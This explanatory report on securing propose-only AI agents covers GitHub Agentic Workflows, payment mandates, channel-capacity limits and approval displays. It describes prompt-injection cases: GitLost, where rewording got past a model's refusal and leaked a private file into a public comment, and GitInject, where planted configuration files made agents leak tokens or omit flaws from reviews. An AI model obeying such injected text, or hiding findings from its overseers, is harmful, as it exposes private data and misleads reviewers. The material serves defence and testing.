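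| Harmful text in a permitted message | Allows it | Allows it | Can show that nobody has changed the text since approval, but not that the text is harmless | Allows it |

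## How does a propose-only system work from request to effect?

None of the controls compared above stops every failure, so working systems combine several. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents in software projects, combines a sandbox and withheld credentials with a propose-only right. It runs on GitHub Actions, a service that automatically starts programs when something happens in a repository, the online store for a project's code. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (working draft, 1 October 2026) sets the rules for turning the agent's proposals into effects. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

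Suppose the invoice company publishes its invoice-reading software on GitHub. Anyone can open an issue, a numbered post that reports a bug or suggests an improvement. The company wants an agent to read each new issue and reply with a comment. Strangers write most of the issues, so the agent reads untrusted text in almost every run.

### One run, from issue to comment

A developer first writes a workflow file. It contains instructions for the agent and a header listing the operations the agent may request. GitHub's compiler turns the file into a series of jobs, each with its own permissions. A run then goes like this:

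1. A stranger opens issue 42, which reports that the software misreads Danish invoices. This starts the run, and a preparatory job cleans the text of the issue.
2. The agent's job starts with a token that can read the repository but not change it. The agent reads the issue and the code.
3. The agent calls the comment tool on the safe-outputs server and supplies the text of a reply. The server checks the format of the request, adds it to a file and reports success.
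4. The agent stops. Its job uploads the file as an artifact, a stored file that later jobs can download.
5. A detection job examines the requests for signs of an attack.
6. A job with write permission downloads the file, checks the requests and posts the comment.

When the server reports success in the third step, it has only recorded the request. According to GitHub's developer documentation, *Safe Outputs*, the server returns an identifier for the queued operation, which the agent can use to make one request depend on another. The writing job doesn't carry out the second request if the first fails, but GitHub doesn't undo the first if the second fails.

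The agent has stopped before any effect occurs, so it can't see the result and try something else. An issue it proposes also has no number yet, so to mention that issue in a comment, the agent uses a temporary label, which the writing job replaces with the real number.

The delay can make a proposal out of date. For example, an agent might be reviewing a proposed code change when its author uploads a newer version. If the proposed change started the workflow, GitHub attaches the review to the version the agent saw, so a favourable review doesn't appear to cover code the agent never read.

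### Keeping write access away from the agent

The specification has four main rules for separating the agent from write access. The first is that the agent's job must never have write permission during the run. GitHub expresses this as a requirement that the set of the agent's permissions and the set of all write permissions have no member in common. A program can check this by reading the compiled workflow, without running the agent.

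The second rule allows requests to pass from the agent's job to the writing job only as stored artifacts, not through environment variables, network connections or shared folders. GitHub's reason is that artifact storage controls access, keeps a log and makes tampering evident.

The third rule limits each writing job to the permissions its operations need. For example, a job that creates issues needs permission to write issues but not to change code. GitHub recommends separate jobs for different kinds of operation but doesn't require them. Developers can also give each kind of operation its own short-lived token, so a fault in the code that posts comments wouldn't expose a token that can start other workflows.

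The fourth rule is that the agent must have no way to reach the writing job's credentials, whether through files, environment variables or a network service. The rule also covers keys for outside services. The agent can request a new task in a project-management service such as Jira or Linear, but the service's key must not appear in the agent's prompt, the tool descriptions, the stored requests or the logs.

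Code changes make the separation harder to maintain because the agent edits files in a shared workspace, where the safe-outputs server has to find the right folder to prepare the change. In September 2026, GitHub added a threat to the draft in which a steered agent plants a folder whose settings falsely identify it as a copy of another repository. The server might then use the attacker's folder in an operation meant for the real one. This is a failure of provenance, because the server identifies the folder from data the agent can write. GitHub now requires the server to first check a list made by the compiler and to search the workspace only if the list has no usable entry.

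The draft describes the server in that attack as holding a GitHub token, but its architecture diagram shows the server with no access to GitHub's interface. A company that relies on the separation should therefore check which token its own server has.

### What the writing job checks

In the workflow's header, the developer lists the types of operation the agent may request. If the developer allows only comments, the agent gets a comment tool but no tool for closing issues. If the developer lists nothing, the agent may create one issue per run, labelled with the workflow's identifier. In every case, the agent can also report that it has nothing to do, or that it lacks a tool or data.

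Each type of request has a maximum count. The default is one for comments and ten for closing pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. If the agent exceeds a limit, GitHub rejects all its requests of that type, because carrying out only some of them could leave the project in an inconsistent state. An attacker could exploit this by making the agent exceed a limit, which would block its legitimate requests of that type.

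The limits also apply to each run separately. If a workflow answers issues from anyone and a stranger opens 100 of them, the agent can post 100 comments without exceeding its limit of one per run. Developers also shouldn't rely on the default limits, since the specification gives a default of three for requests to add labels and the GitHub documentation gives five.

Format validation compares each request with a schema. A comment must have text and can't exceed 65,536 characters, including an automatic footer. It can mention at most ten other users and, by default, include at most 50 links. The server checks these limits when the agent makes the call, so the agent can shorten a long comment and try again. The writing job repeats the check in case someone has altered the stored file.

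GitHub also removes any field that isn't in the schema. Some facts about a request must come from trusted software, even if the agent supplies them too. For instance, the writing job itself measures the size of a code change, because a steered agent could describe a large change as a small one.

The writing job then cleans the content. It removes invisible characters and hidden HTML comments, and disables mentions of users who aren't on an approved list. It also puts a backslash before a command at the start of a comment, so that text such as "/close this issue" doesn't trigger another program. If the developer has listed permitted web domains, the job replaces links to other domains with a notice.

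The cleaning rules exempt text formatted as code to avoid damaging program examples. A forbidden web address could therefore survive inside a code example, where a reader might copy it. GitHub also scans for text that resembles a credential, but rates this scan as only moderately effective because it can miss unfamiliar formats.

### A second agent looks for threats

The checks on type, count and format follow fixed rules, but threat detection relies on another AI agent. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a separate job in which this agent examines the stored requests, any code changes and the original instructions. It looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and requests outside the workflow's purpose. In the standard arrangement, the writing jobs run only if the agent finds no threat.

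The detection agent normally uses the same AI engine as the first agent, with a prompt focused on security. An attacker who can influence the first agent's output can therefore get text to the detection agent and might manipulate both. The separation still helps because a deceived detection agent has no write permission, and the fixed checks still apply. Developers can also add conventional scanners, such as one that searches for working keys.

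There is also a warn mode, in which a detected threat doesn't stop every request. Under the GitHub rules, the response depends on the operation:

| Requested operation | Response to a detected threat in warn mode |
|---|---|
| Post a comment, create an issue or open a pull request | Carry it out with a prominent caution and a hidden marker |
| Add code to an existing pull request | Open a new pull request with the caution instead |
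| Merge a pull request, close an issue or change labels | Refuse |

The table reflects how easily someone can review the result. A person can read a suspicious comment and delete it, whereas a merge changes code that other people may already be using. But a comment can do harm as soon as someone reads it, so warn mode suits a private project better than one with thousands of readers.

### Preview mode

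In preview mode, which GitHub calls "staged" mode, the system processes the agent's requests without making any changes. It produces a summary with the full title, text and labels of everything it would have created. Developers can turn on this mode for the whole workflow or for one type of operation. For example, the invoice company could let its agent post comments normally but only preview pull requests.

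GitHub recommends preview mode for testing a workflow before using it for real. The developer reads the previews, adjusts the instructions or limits, and then turns the mode off. Reviewing the previews doesn't approve any later action. Once the mode is off, the agent reads new issues and writes requests that may be quite different from those the developer saw. A workflow that behaved well on twenty ordinary bug reports could still fail on the first malicious one.

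### Who chooses the target

A request to close an issue also needs a target, the particular issue to close. Suppose the company allows its agent to close issues, and text hidden in issue 42 persuades the agent to request the closure of issue 7, which reports a serious security flaw. The result depends on the target setting:

| Target setting | Who chooses the issue | Result of the request to close issue 7 |
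|---|---|---|
| "triggering", the default | The event that started the run | Issue 42 closes |
| A fixed number, such as 15 | The developer | Issue 15 closes |
| "*" | The agent | Issue 7 closes |

With the first two settings, the writing job must ignore any number the agent supplies. The attacker can't reach issue 7, but the job may still close an issue nobody meant to close. For discussions of code changes, GitHub's writing job instead refuses the request if the agent asks to resolve a discussion outside the permitted pull request. Refusing seems better in general, because a mismatch suggests something has gone wrong with the agent.

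The "*" setting lets the agent choose which issue to change, so an attacker who steers that choice can turn the writing job into a confused deputy. The default setting avoids this by fixing the target before the agent reads anything, much as a separate capability for each supplier does. Some workflows need the agent to choose, such as one that searches old issues for duplicates. In those cases, the developer can restrict the choice to issues with a certain label or title prefix.

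GitHub requires the writing job to enforce the setting while it runs. Telling the agent to stay with the current issue isn't enough, nor is omitting the issue number from the tool's schema. GitHub added this requirement for several operations in September 2026 and called for automated tests to confirm that the job enforces the setting.

Operations can also target another repository. One part of the draft says the writing job must reject all such requests if there is no list of permitted repositories, but another says an empty list imposes no restriction. Developers can avoid the ambiguity by listing the repositories they want to permit.

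The target also matters for secrecy, because an agent that reads a private repository could copy its contents into a comment on a public one. By default, GitHub limits the flow of private data into public places, including public logs. Developers can turn this protection off unless they compile the workflow in strict mode, which rejects the setting.

### Memory shared between runs

An agent can save notes in a folder for later runs so it doesn't have to study the whole project each time. An attacker can use these notes to influence a run that never reads the attacker's text. For example, a stranger's pull request could lead the agent to note that the project's payment tests are unreliable and that it should ignore their failures. A week later, an agent working only on approved code might read the note and follow it.

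GitHub therefore separates memory by trust level. From most to least trusted, the levels are "merged" for code that has passed review and joined the project, "approved" for pull requests that reviewers have accepted, "unapproved" for other open pull requests, and "none" for workflows with no trust policy. Runs at each level save their notes separately. Before a run starts, the system copies in notes from higher levels, but never from lower ones. If two notes conflict, the more trusted one takes precedence. An agent working on a stranger's pull request can thus use notes from trusted runs without passing its own notes to them.

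A change in the workflow's policy on trusted content also starts a new memory. Otherwise, notes saved under a loose policy could influence runs under a stricter one.

All four levels have branches in the same stored folder, and GitHub acknowledges that a compromised machine could alter the records that keep them apart. The draft guards against this by naming each level's stored copies differently, so that a trusted run doesn't load a copy saved by an untrusted one. But if the system finds no suitable copy, as a last resort it looks for any name that begins with "memory-", which, as written, would match copies from every level. GitHub included this fallback to help projects move from an older format and says that a future major version must remove it.

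### Changes without human review

Some configurations apply changes without anyone reviewing them first. According to the GitHub documentation, a workflow may automatically publish content, update labels and similar information, or merge pull requests. Whether a person must approve depends on the type of operation, the developer's settings and the project's own rules. In the issue 42 example, the agent's comment would appear publicly without anyone at the company having read it.

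Merging is experimental and has more conditions than commenting. The writing job checks that the project's required tests have passed, that the pull request meets any review requirements and that reviewers have no unresolved objections. It can't merge into a protected branch or the default branch, which usually holds the main version of the code. It can merge only into a branch that has its own open pull request. So an automatic merge can't put code directly into the main version, but it can add code to a larger change that someone later merges.

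The GitHub specification rejects three other ways to manage the risk. Forbidding agents to write would limit them to giving advice, and giving them broad permissions would accept too much risk for the sake of convenience. The specification says manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation, but it offers no measurements, and how far this is true depends on the operation. Approving every label on a busy project would take a lot of work, but a company that merges two agent-written changes a week could easily have someone read both. The system allows such review, since pull requests start as drafts by default and a project can require approval before anyone merges them.

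GitHub acknowledges that, even within the configured limits, an agent may produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content". For instance, text in issue 42 might lead the agent to recommend turning off the software's bank-account check until the company fixes the Danish invoices. No fixed rule would stop this comment, because it would be of a permitted type, within the limit, correctly formatted, free of links and on the right issue. The detection agent might flag it. GitHub recommends monitoring, looking for unusual activity and periodic review, but these may all happen after users have read the comment.

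### Signed mandates for payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol applies a similar separation to shopping. In the first version, published in September 2025, the user gives permission through a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the user has agreed to. Later versions may use different names and details.

Suppose the invoice company also uses an agent to buy office supplies. If the accountant is present, the agent finds a shop, and the shop prepares and signs a cart listing the items and total price. The accountant checks the cart and signs a cart mandate, typically with a key on her own device. The agent can carry the mandate to the other parties, but it can't change the items or the price without invalidating the signatures.

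If the accountant won't be present, she can sign an intent mandate in advance that describes what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as printer paper for no more than 100 euros before Friday. The card network and the bank that issued the card receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an AI agent took part and whether she was present.

A credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the card details instead of the agent. It acts as the broker, supplying what the payment requires. The mandate resembles a capability token, except that it is signed by the user rather than by a policy engine.

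GitHub doesn't need a signature of this kind for each request because it runs both the agent's job and the writing job, and the developer's settings govern both. A purchase involves a shop, a wallet and a bank that may have no other evidence of what the user wanted, so the request has to include the permission.

An intent mandate lets the agent choose the shop and product, whereas a cart mandate leaves it no choices about the purchase. Under an intent mandate, a misleading product page could persuade the agent to pay 99 euros for paper worth 20, and the purchase would still meet the accountant's conditions.

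## What harm can still be done through the content of a proposal?

An attacker who steers a propose-only agent can't make the executor go beyond the agent's permissions, but can choose any proposal they allow. For example, the attacker can choose almost any text for a GitHub comment, up to the length limit, and any amount up to 5,000 euros for a payment to supplier B. The possible harm depends on how much a permitted proposal can vary and on what people and programs later do with it.

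### Six kinds of attack

Each kind of attack breaks a different property that the company relies on but that a check of permissions doesn't establish.

The proposal may be inaccurate, as when an attacker steers the agent into proposing to pay supplier B for supplier A's invoice. The company is allowed to pay B, an approved supplier, but doesn't owe it this money. A stranger would gain nothing from this attack, so the attacker is probably someone at B or someone who has taken over B's bank account.

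An agent can leak private data by including it in an output it is allowed to produce. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. A coding agent may have good reason to post a screenshot, but a check that allows images would let through a screenshot of a customer's bill as well as one of a test page.

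Proposed code is harmless as text, but a program may later run it. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes tricking GitHub's Copilot agent into adding a flaw to a project's build pipeline, the programs that automatically compile and test code. An attacker could then trigger the flaw from an ordinary account. The attack required only a plausible feature request that a maintainer would assign to Copilot without being able to see the malicious instructions. Withholding keys from the agent doesn't help if the build pipeline has keys and runs whatever the agent wrote.

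A proposal's text can also influence a second agent that has more authority. Suppose the invoice agent can't change supplier records but can attach a note to a payment, and another agent reads those notes and can update the records. A note could lead the second agent to replace A's account number, even though the company meant to keep the two agents' permissions separate. Some systems let a proposal start another agent directly. GitHub, for example, documents a separate token for workflows that assign agents to issues or pull requests.

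Two actions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. The invoice agent might have permission to update a supplier's contact address and to ask a supplier to confirm new bank details. A steered agent could replace supplier A's address with a thief's, then ask the thief to confirm the thief's own account as the supplier's. A check that considers each action alone would allow both. AgentCap refuses combinations of permissions that its developers have listed, but someone has to think of each combination first. Twenty operations form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and some combinations may be dangerous only in a certain order or with certain targets.

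Finally, the set of proposals may be misleading or unmanageable even if each proposal is correct. The agent could submit B's invoices promptly and never submit A's, until A stops deliveries. When comparing quotes for office furniture, it could put forward only the three that make B look cheap. It could also submit so many proposals that the useful ones get lost. GitHub gives the example of an agent that one day adds noisy comments to every open issue. A limit on the number of proposals can prevent this, but an executor can't check proposals that the agent never submits.

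### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Security showed how a stranger could make a GitHub Agentic Workflow publish a file from a private repository. The test, which Levi describes in *GitLost*, combined two permitted actions to put private data into text the workflow was allowed to publish.

The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and could reply with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, public and private.

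Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository, worded as a routine request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automatic process assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent then fetched the README, the file that introduces a project, from one public and one private repository. The contents of both files appeared in a public comment on the issue. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the researchers also targeted another public repository, which had no README.

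The attacker only had to open an issue in the public repository, which strangers can normally do. The workflow already had permission to read the private repository, so the attacker didn't need to steal a key. The attacker didn't need permission to write there either, because the attack only copied a file out. The workflow's own comment tool then published the copy.

According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), GitHub's published guidance recommended giving the agent as few permissions as possible, limiting its direct access to secrets, and sending write operations through separate jobs. Those jobs check the type, number and format of the agent's requests, but a comment containing a README can pass all these checks.

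The model was another safeguard. It refused the researchers' instruction when they gave it on its own. After trying several variations, they found that a small change in wording made the model treat the instruction as part of its existing task and comply. The refusal depended on the model's behaviour, which anyone able to open issues could test repeatedly.

Noma used its own repositories, so the test didn't expose another organisation's data. A README is rarely a company's most sensitive file, but an agent with read access to a whole repository could have fetched other files. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra, who advises companies with such agents to consider everything in their private repositories "one well-crafted issue away from public".

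Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had earlier found a closely similar exploit of GitHub's MCP server. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the combination behind it the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Microsoft (2026) similarly considers AI workflows that process untrusted GitHub content high-risk if they also have access to secrets, tools for reading files or outside communication channels. Microsoft began its research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories, including one hidden in a part of an issue that browsers don't display.

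### Product flaw or misconfiguration?

Noma told GitHub about GitLost before publishing. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub didn't respond to questions from the news site The Register. Noma had proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it when the article appeared.

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub Agentic Workflows, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* calls it a "security defect". On this view, GitHub sold a product whose protections were supposed to prevent such a leak but didn't.

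Others blame the way Noma had set up the workflow. Expert Insights attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that the researchers could bypass with the right wording. Wing Security, which sells security software, argues that the attacker exploited no software vulnerability and only got an agent to use permissions it already had. MCP Directory's *GitLost* says the problem extends beyond GitHub, because any agent that connects an MCP server to a build system could fail in the same way.

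GitHub's documentation supports the second view on one point. To use GitHub's remote tools across repositories, a workflow needs a token with access to those repositories, which someone has to create and store as a secret. Noma's workflow therefore probably couldn't have read the private repository under the default settings.

But the extra token explains only how the agent could read the file, not why the system let an agent with that access reply in public to text from a stranger. Developers may have good reasons to give an agent access to several repositories, and they can easily overlook how this affects an unrelated comment tool. A product that allows both this access and public replies, and relies on the model to keep private content out of those replies, has a design weakness, even if each setting works as documented.

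A program can block the GitLost leak without recognising the prompt injection. The Next Web says GitLost has no code fix, which is reasonable as a statement about prompt injection in general. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, sets out a rule for blocking such leaks. The system gives the agent and each resource a secrecy label, which is a set of tags. The agent may write to a resource only if the resource's label contains every tag in the agent's label.

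Suppose an agent that can read a private repository has the label {private}, and a public issue has the empty label {}. The issue's label doesn't contain "private", so the system refuses any comment the agent proposes there, regardless of its content. The agent can still comment in the private repository, which is also labelled {private}. This rule would have stopped the GitLost comment if the system had labelled the agent and the repositories correctly.

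### GitInject

GitLost showed that one attack could succeed, but it did not show how other products compare. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attack scenarios on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline to review proposed code or respond to issues. Such workflows are common. A search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's tool, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

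These agents have more power than an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows. In the threat model, they hold a token that can write to the repository and can run commands on their host machine. The attacker is an outsider who can only open pull requests, post comments or contribute files to a pull request. No maintainer approves a run before it starts.

For each run, GitInject creates a temporary repository on GitHub, installs the workflow and submits the attack as an outsider would. If a successful attack would leave a trace, such as a leaked token in a comment, a program checks the repository for it. Isbarov and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether an attack had misled a code review, then read every reported verdict themselves. They ran each scenario five times.

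Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack. Isbarov and colleagues sorted the results by categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods. Attempts to access credentials succeeded in 5 of 10 combinations of attack and workflow, attempts to evade defences in 5 of 6, attempts to gather information in 1 of 3, and attempts to cause disruption or damage in all 4.

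The most serious attacks used configuration files. Many projects include a file of standing instructions for AI agents, and an outsider can add or change one in a pull request. When the workflow copies the proposed files onto its machine for the agent to review, the agent's software loads the outsider's file as instructions from the project's owners. This is a failure of provenance, because the software trusts the text based on its file name and location.

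Models that resisted instructions in a pull request's description often followed them in a configuration file. OpenAI's GPT-5 resisted both attacks through descriptions and issues but neither of the two through configuration files. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview resisted all four attacks through descriptions and issues but neither of those through configuration files. Two of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted every attack in this comparison. A better model therefore helps, but the underlying flaw is that the software gives a stranger's file the owner's authority.

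One attack targeted only the agent's judgement. A pull request contained a subtle security flaw and a configuration file that narrowed what the reviewer, Claude, should look for. Claude followed the file and didn't report the flaw, though it did report it when the file was absent. The attacker needed no key and no forbidden action, because the attack worked by getting Claude to leave the flaw out of its review.

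Isbarov and colleagues then tested several defences against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and counted how many of five legitimate review tasks still worked.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks that worked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Not saving the repository token with the copied code | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
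| Removing the type of file used for agent instructions | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Letting the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Running only for trusted contributors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Token, tool and file defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Those three, for trusted contributors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The advice-only defence looks useless in the table partly because of how Isbarov and colleagues defined success. Their attacks aimed to leak a key, corrupt a review or run up the bill for the model, and an agent can do all of these without merging anything. The defence did prevent the agent from merging bad code by itself, but it left credentials where the agent could reach them, so it isn't a full propose-only design.

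Restricting tools blocked the tested thefts of credentials, so the five attacks that remained give a better idea of what a full design would leave open. Four manipulated the agent's judgement, and one made the company pay for needless use of the model. Accepting only trusted contributors stopped all nine attacks, but only by refusing to review anyone else's work, and it wouldn't help with a malicious configuration file that the project had already accepted.

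These results don't give a general success rate, since Isbarov and colleagues chose the attacks and changed one setting in Google's workflow to make its secrets available to pull requests from outside. The providers may also have changed their products after learning of the attacks. Five runs are also too few to rule out an attack, since one that failed all five could still have a success rate of up to 43.4 per cent per run, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval.

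GitInject also raises doubts about tests that only simulate an agent's tools. Isbarov and colleagues compared its results with predictions from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Suresh and Gao used, for 69 possible attack routes. Fourteen worked on GitHub, but AgentDojo predicted only four of those. It also predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. AgentDojo wasn't designed to imitate GitHub's machines, where a token may be stored in a file that the simulation lacks. Its results are therefore weak evidence about systems where the outcome depends on such details.

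### Lampson's confinement problem

The leak in GitLost is an instance of a problem Lampson described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants the program to return its result without passing the data to anyone else, including the program's owner.

Lampson found three ways the data might escape. The program could store the data somewhere the program's owner can read later, such as a file. It could use a legitimate channel, an output it has to produce anyway. His example is the bill for the service, since the program could encode information by varying the bill. Finally, the program could use a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication. For instance, it could make the computer busy or idle in a pattern that another program can measure.

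A sandbox can block many routes through files and the network. But a proposal is a legitimate channel, like the bill in Lampson's example, and the company can't block it without making the agent useless. Lampson's answer was to let the customer determine what the program may put into such channels and have trusted software enforce this. A company does the same when it replaces free text with a short list of choices.

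### How much can a proposal carry?

A channel's capacity is the number of bits it can carry, where one bit distinguishes between two possibilities. An agent that chooses one of N options can send log₂ N bits, and one that makes n such choices can send n × log₂ N. For example, an agent that adds one of eight labels to an issue can send 3 bits, because 2³ = 8.

Suppose the agent can read a 256-bit encryption key. At three bits per label, it would need 86 labels to send the whole key to someone who can see them. Every label could look reasonable, and no proposal would contain anything resembling a key. If the agent could write comments, it would need only one, because the key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, well within GitHub's limit for a comment.

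The result changes if the agent controls something else as well.

| What the agent chooses | Options | Bits per proposal | Proposals needed for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 8 labels, on a fixed issue | 8 | 3 | 86 |
| One of 8 labels, on any of 100 issues | 800 | 9.6 | 27 |
| A payment of up to 5,000 euros, in whole cents | 500,000 | 18.9 | 14 |
| The text of a comment | Practically unlimited | More than 256 | 1 |

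In the payment example, the attacker is an approved supplier who reads a message encoded in the amounts it receives, much as the bill carries leaked information in Lampson's example. If the executor requires each amount to match a genuine invoice, the agent no longer chooses the amount and can't use it to send a message.

These leaks can happen only if the agent can read the secret and an outsider can see the output. Strangers can't learn anything from a label in a private repository, for example, because they can't see it. A broker keeps the bank key from the agent, so the agent can't reveal it, but the agent may still read supplier prices, customer names or a password that someone left in a document.

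The figures are upper limits for the choices in the table. A real agent might make mistakes when encoding the key, and the attacker would then need more proposals to correct them. But the agent may also have choices the company has overlooked. If it can decline to add a label, it has nine options instead of eight, and 81 opportunities are enough to encode the key. The order and timing of proposals can carry information too.

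Restricting the agent to a few choices protects long secrets, such as encryption keys, much better than short ones. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, so five labels could reveal it. A single label could reveal whether the company plans to close an office.

### What each restriction achieves

Replacing free text with fixed choices slows leaks and removes two other dangers. A label such as "bug" contains no code for a later program to run and no sentence that could persuade a second agent. The label can still start another workflow if someone has set one to respond to it. The agent can also choose wrongly, for example by marking a report of a serious flaw as a duplicate. And the agent can no longer explain a problem or answer a question, which may have been the reason for using a language model.

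Fixed targets prevent the agent from choosing where an action takes effect. In the label example, this reduces the capacity from 9.6 bits to 3. For invoices, trusted software could select the supplier from the record that the invoice belongs to, so the agent couldn't pay supplier B for goods from supplier A. It could still propose the wrong amount. The agent can also still leak a secret through a fixed target if the attacker can see the target. In GitLost, the target was the attacker's own issue.

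Cumulative limits restrict the total effect of many proposals. A limit of 5,000 euros per payment still allows a loss of 50,000 euros over ten payments, whereas a weekly limit of 10,000 euros would block further payments after two of that size. The total has to cover all runs. Under GitHub's per-run limits, a stranger whose issues start runs could open 86 issues and get one label on each.

For a leak, the right limit depends on how long the secret remains useful. Suppose the company replaces its key every week. With ten labels a day, the agent could reveal 210 of the 256 bits before the change. An attacker who can test guesses on their own computers could feasibly find the other 46, which have about 70 trillion combinations. With five labels a day, the agent could reveal only 105 bits, leaving 151, which is far too many to guess.

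The strongest protection for private data is to forbid an agent from reading it in any run that can write publicly. The agent's public proposals then can't reveal the data, whether they are labels or long comments. A company could use one agent to answer strangers from public documents and another to work on private code and report only to staff. The two agents must not share notes, or private data could pass between them. The company also has to classify its data correctly, because the rule won't protect a password in a public repository or a confidential file marked as public.

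A drawback of this separation is that the public agent couldn't tell a customer that a private team has already fixed a bug. If that matters, a staff member could copy the relevant fact into a public document, which makes disclosure a deliberate decision.

GitHub Next applies a second rule to writing, based on integrity labels, which record how far the system trusts a source. An agent can write to a resource only if the agent's label contains every tag in the resource's label. For example, an agent without the tag "merged" can't write to a resource that has it. The rule can keep an agent with low integrity from placing text where a more trusted agent would read it, but it doesn't protect secrets.

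The next table leaves out integrity labels and shows what the other four restrictions do against each kind of attack.

| Attack | Fixed choices | Fixed targets | Cumulative limits | No private reading with public writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument | Leaves wrong choices open | Stop a wrong payee, but not a wrong amount | Cap the total loss | No effect |
| Private data in permitted text | Slow the leak, but may not protect short secrets | Remove the signal in the choice of target | Cap the amount revealed | Stops it if the data have the right labels |
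| Code that runs later | Stop it if no option contains code | Limit which projects it can reach | Little effect, because one change may be enough | No effect on the code itself |
| Text that steers a second agent | Remove persuasive text, but a choice may still start an agent | Keep the text from agents that don't read the target | Little effect, because one message may be enough | No effect |
| Harmful combination | Leave fewer combinations | Leave fewer combinations | Stop those that depend on repetition | Stops only this combination |
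| Flooding | No effect | Confines it to the permitted targets | Stop it, but may block legitimate proposals too | No effect |
| Omission or biased selection | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

None of these restrictions can make the agent submit an invoice it has left out. To find the omission, the company needs to record the invoices it receives without using the agent, and have a program compare this record with the proposals each day. A biased comparison of quotes is harder to detect, because the agent may have a legitimate reason to prefer some of them. The company could have a program collect every quote and show the full list beside the agent's selection.

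## Can a human reviewer stop a harmful proposal?

Some harmful proposals, such as an inflated payment to an approved supplier, pass every permission check. Many products therefore ask a person to approve an agent's actions before they take effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, counts 15 production systems that pause the agent for approval.

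Approval works as a safeguard only if the reviewer sees the real action, understands its consequences and has time to judge it, and the executor runs exactly what the reviewer approved. Good software can show the real action and run only that action, but whether the reviewer understands the consequences and has enough time depends largely on the reviewer and the workload.

### Showing the real action

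In many products, the agent itself writes the approval request. If a tampered email has manipulated the invoice agent, the accountant might read "usual payment to supplier A" when the proposal contains the thief's account number. The attacker would then control both the payment and the description she relies on to approve it. Researchers have already made approval displays in coding tools show a false description of the action awaiting approval.

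Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, gives the name consent integrity to the property that such displays lack. It has four parts:

1. Truthful rendering: a trusted program builds the display from the action itself, not from the agent's description.
2. Faithfulness: the display includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads credentials and whether it destroys anything permanently.
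3. Trusted path: the agent cannot alter or cover the display, or answer the request itself.
4. Binding: no other action can run under the approval.

The idea comes from digital signatures, where a signer should see exactly what the signature covers. Some banking devices achieve this with a screen that the customer's computer cannot tamper with. Weng considers AI agents a harder case because the program that normally writes the summary is the one under attack. The action may also be a low-level command whose effect is hard to work out.

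Weng's prototype for coding agents starts from the command the agent is trying to run. It decodes any encoded parts and, if the command runs a script, reads the script too. It also records where files came from, so it can warn that a command would run code downloaded from the internet. The display lists these facts beside the actual command. If the prototype can't determine what a command does, it marks the command "uninspectable" and asks the user. After approval, it compares hashes and refuses to run anything other than what the user approved, as an executor does with a token bound to an exact action.

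Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands. One contains 1,330 ways of misusing ordinary Unix programs. The prototype flagged 90.0 per cent of them, 405 with a specific warning and 792 as uninspectable. It let the other 10.0 per cent through without a prompt because they all used programs on its list of trusted tools. The other collection has 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0 per cent of them uninspectable. A shorter list of trusted tools would catch more misuse but produce even more prompts.

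These figures cover only the analysis of commands. Weng assumes that the agent has no other way to act and cannot tamper with the display, but the prototype enforces neither condition. Some existing software also lacks binding. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports that in four of eight agent runtimes (the programs that run agents), the action could still change after approval.

A propose-only system for payments avoids most of the problem of commands that a reviewer can't inspect. Its typed executor accepts only payments, so it can always display the payee, account number and amount.

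### Dynamic linking

European payment rules contain a similar requirement, called dynamic linking. It is in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which applied from 14 September 2019, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *RTS on strong customer authentication and common and secure open standards* (2018). The rule covers payments that require the customer to prove their identity in more than one way, for example with a password and a code from a phone.

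*Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* requires the payment service to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either must invalidate it. The payment service must also protect the displayed information from tampering.

The invoice company could apply the same rule to its agent's proposals. The executor would display the amount, the name and the account number. The accountant's approval would then produce a code that works only for that payment.

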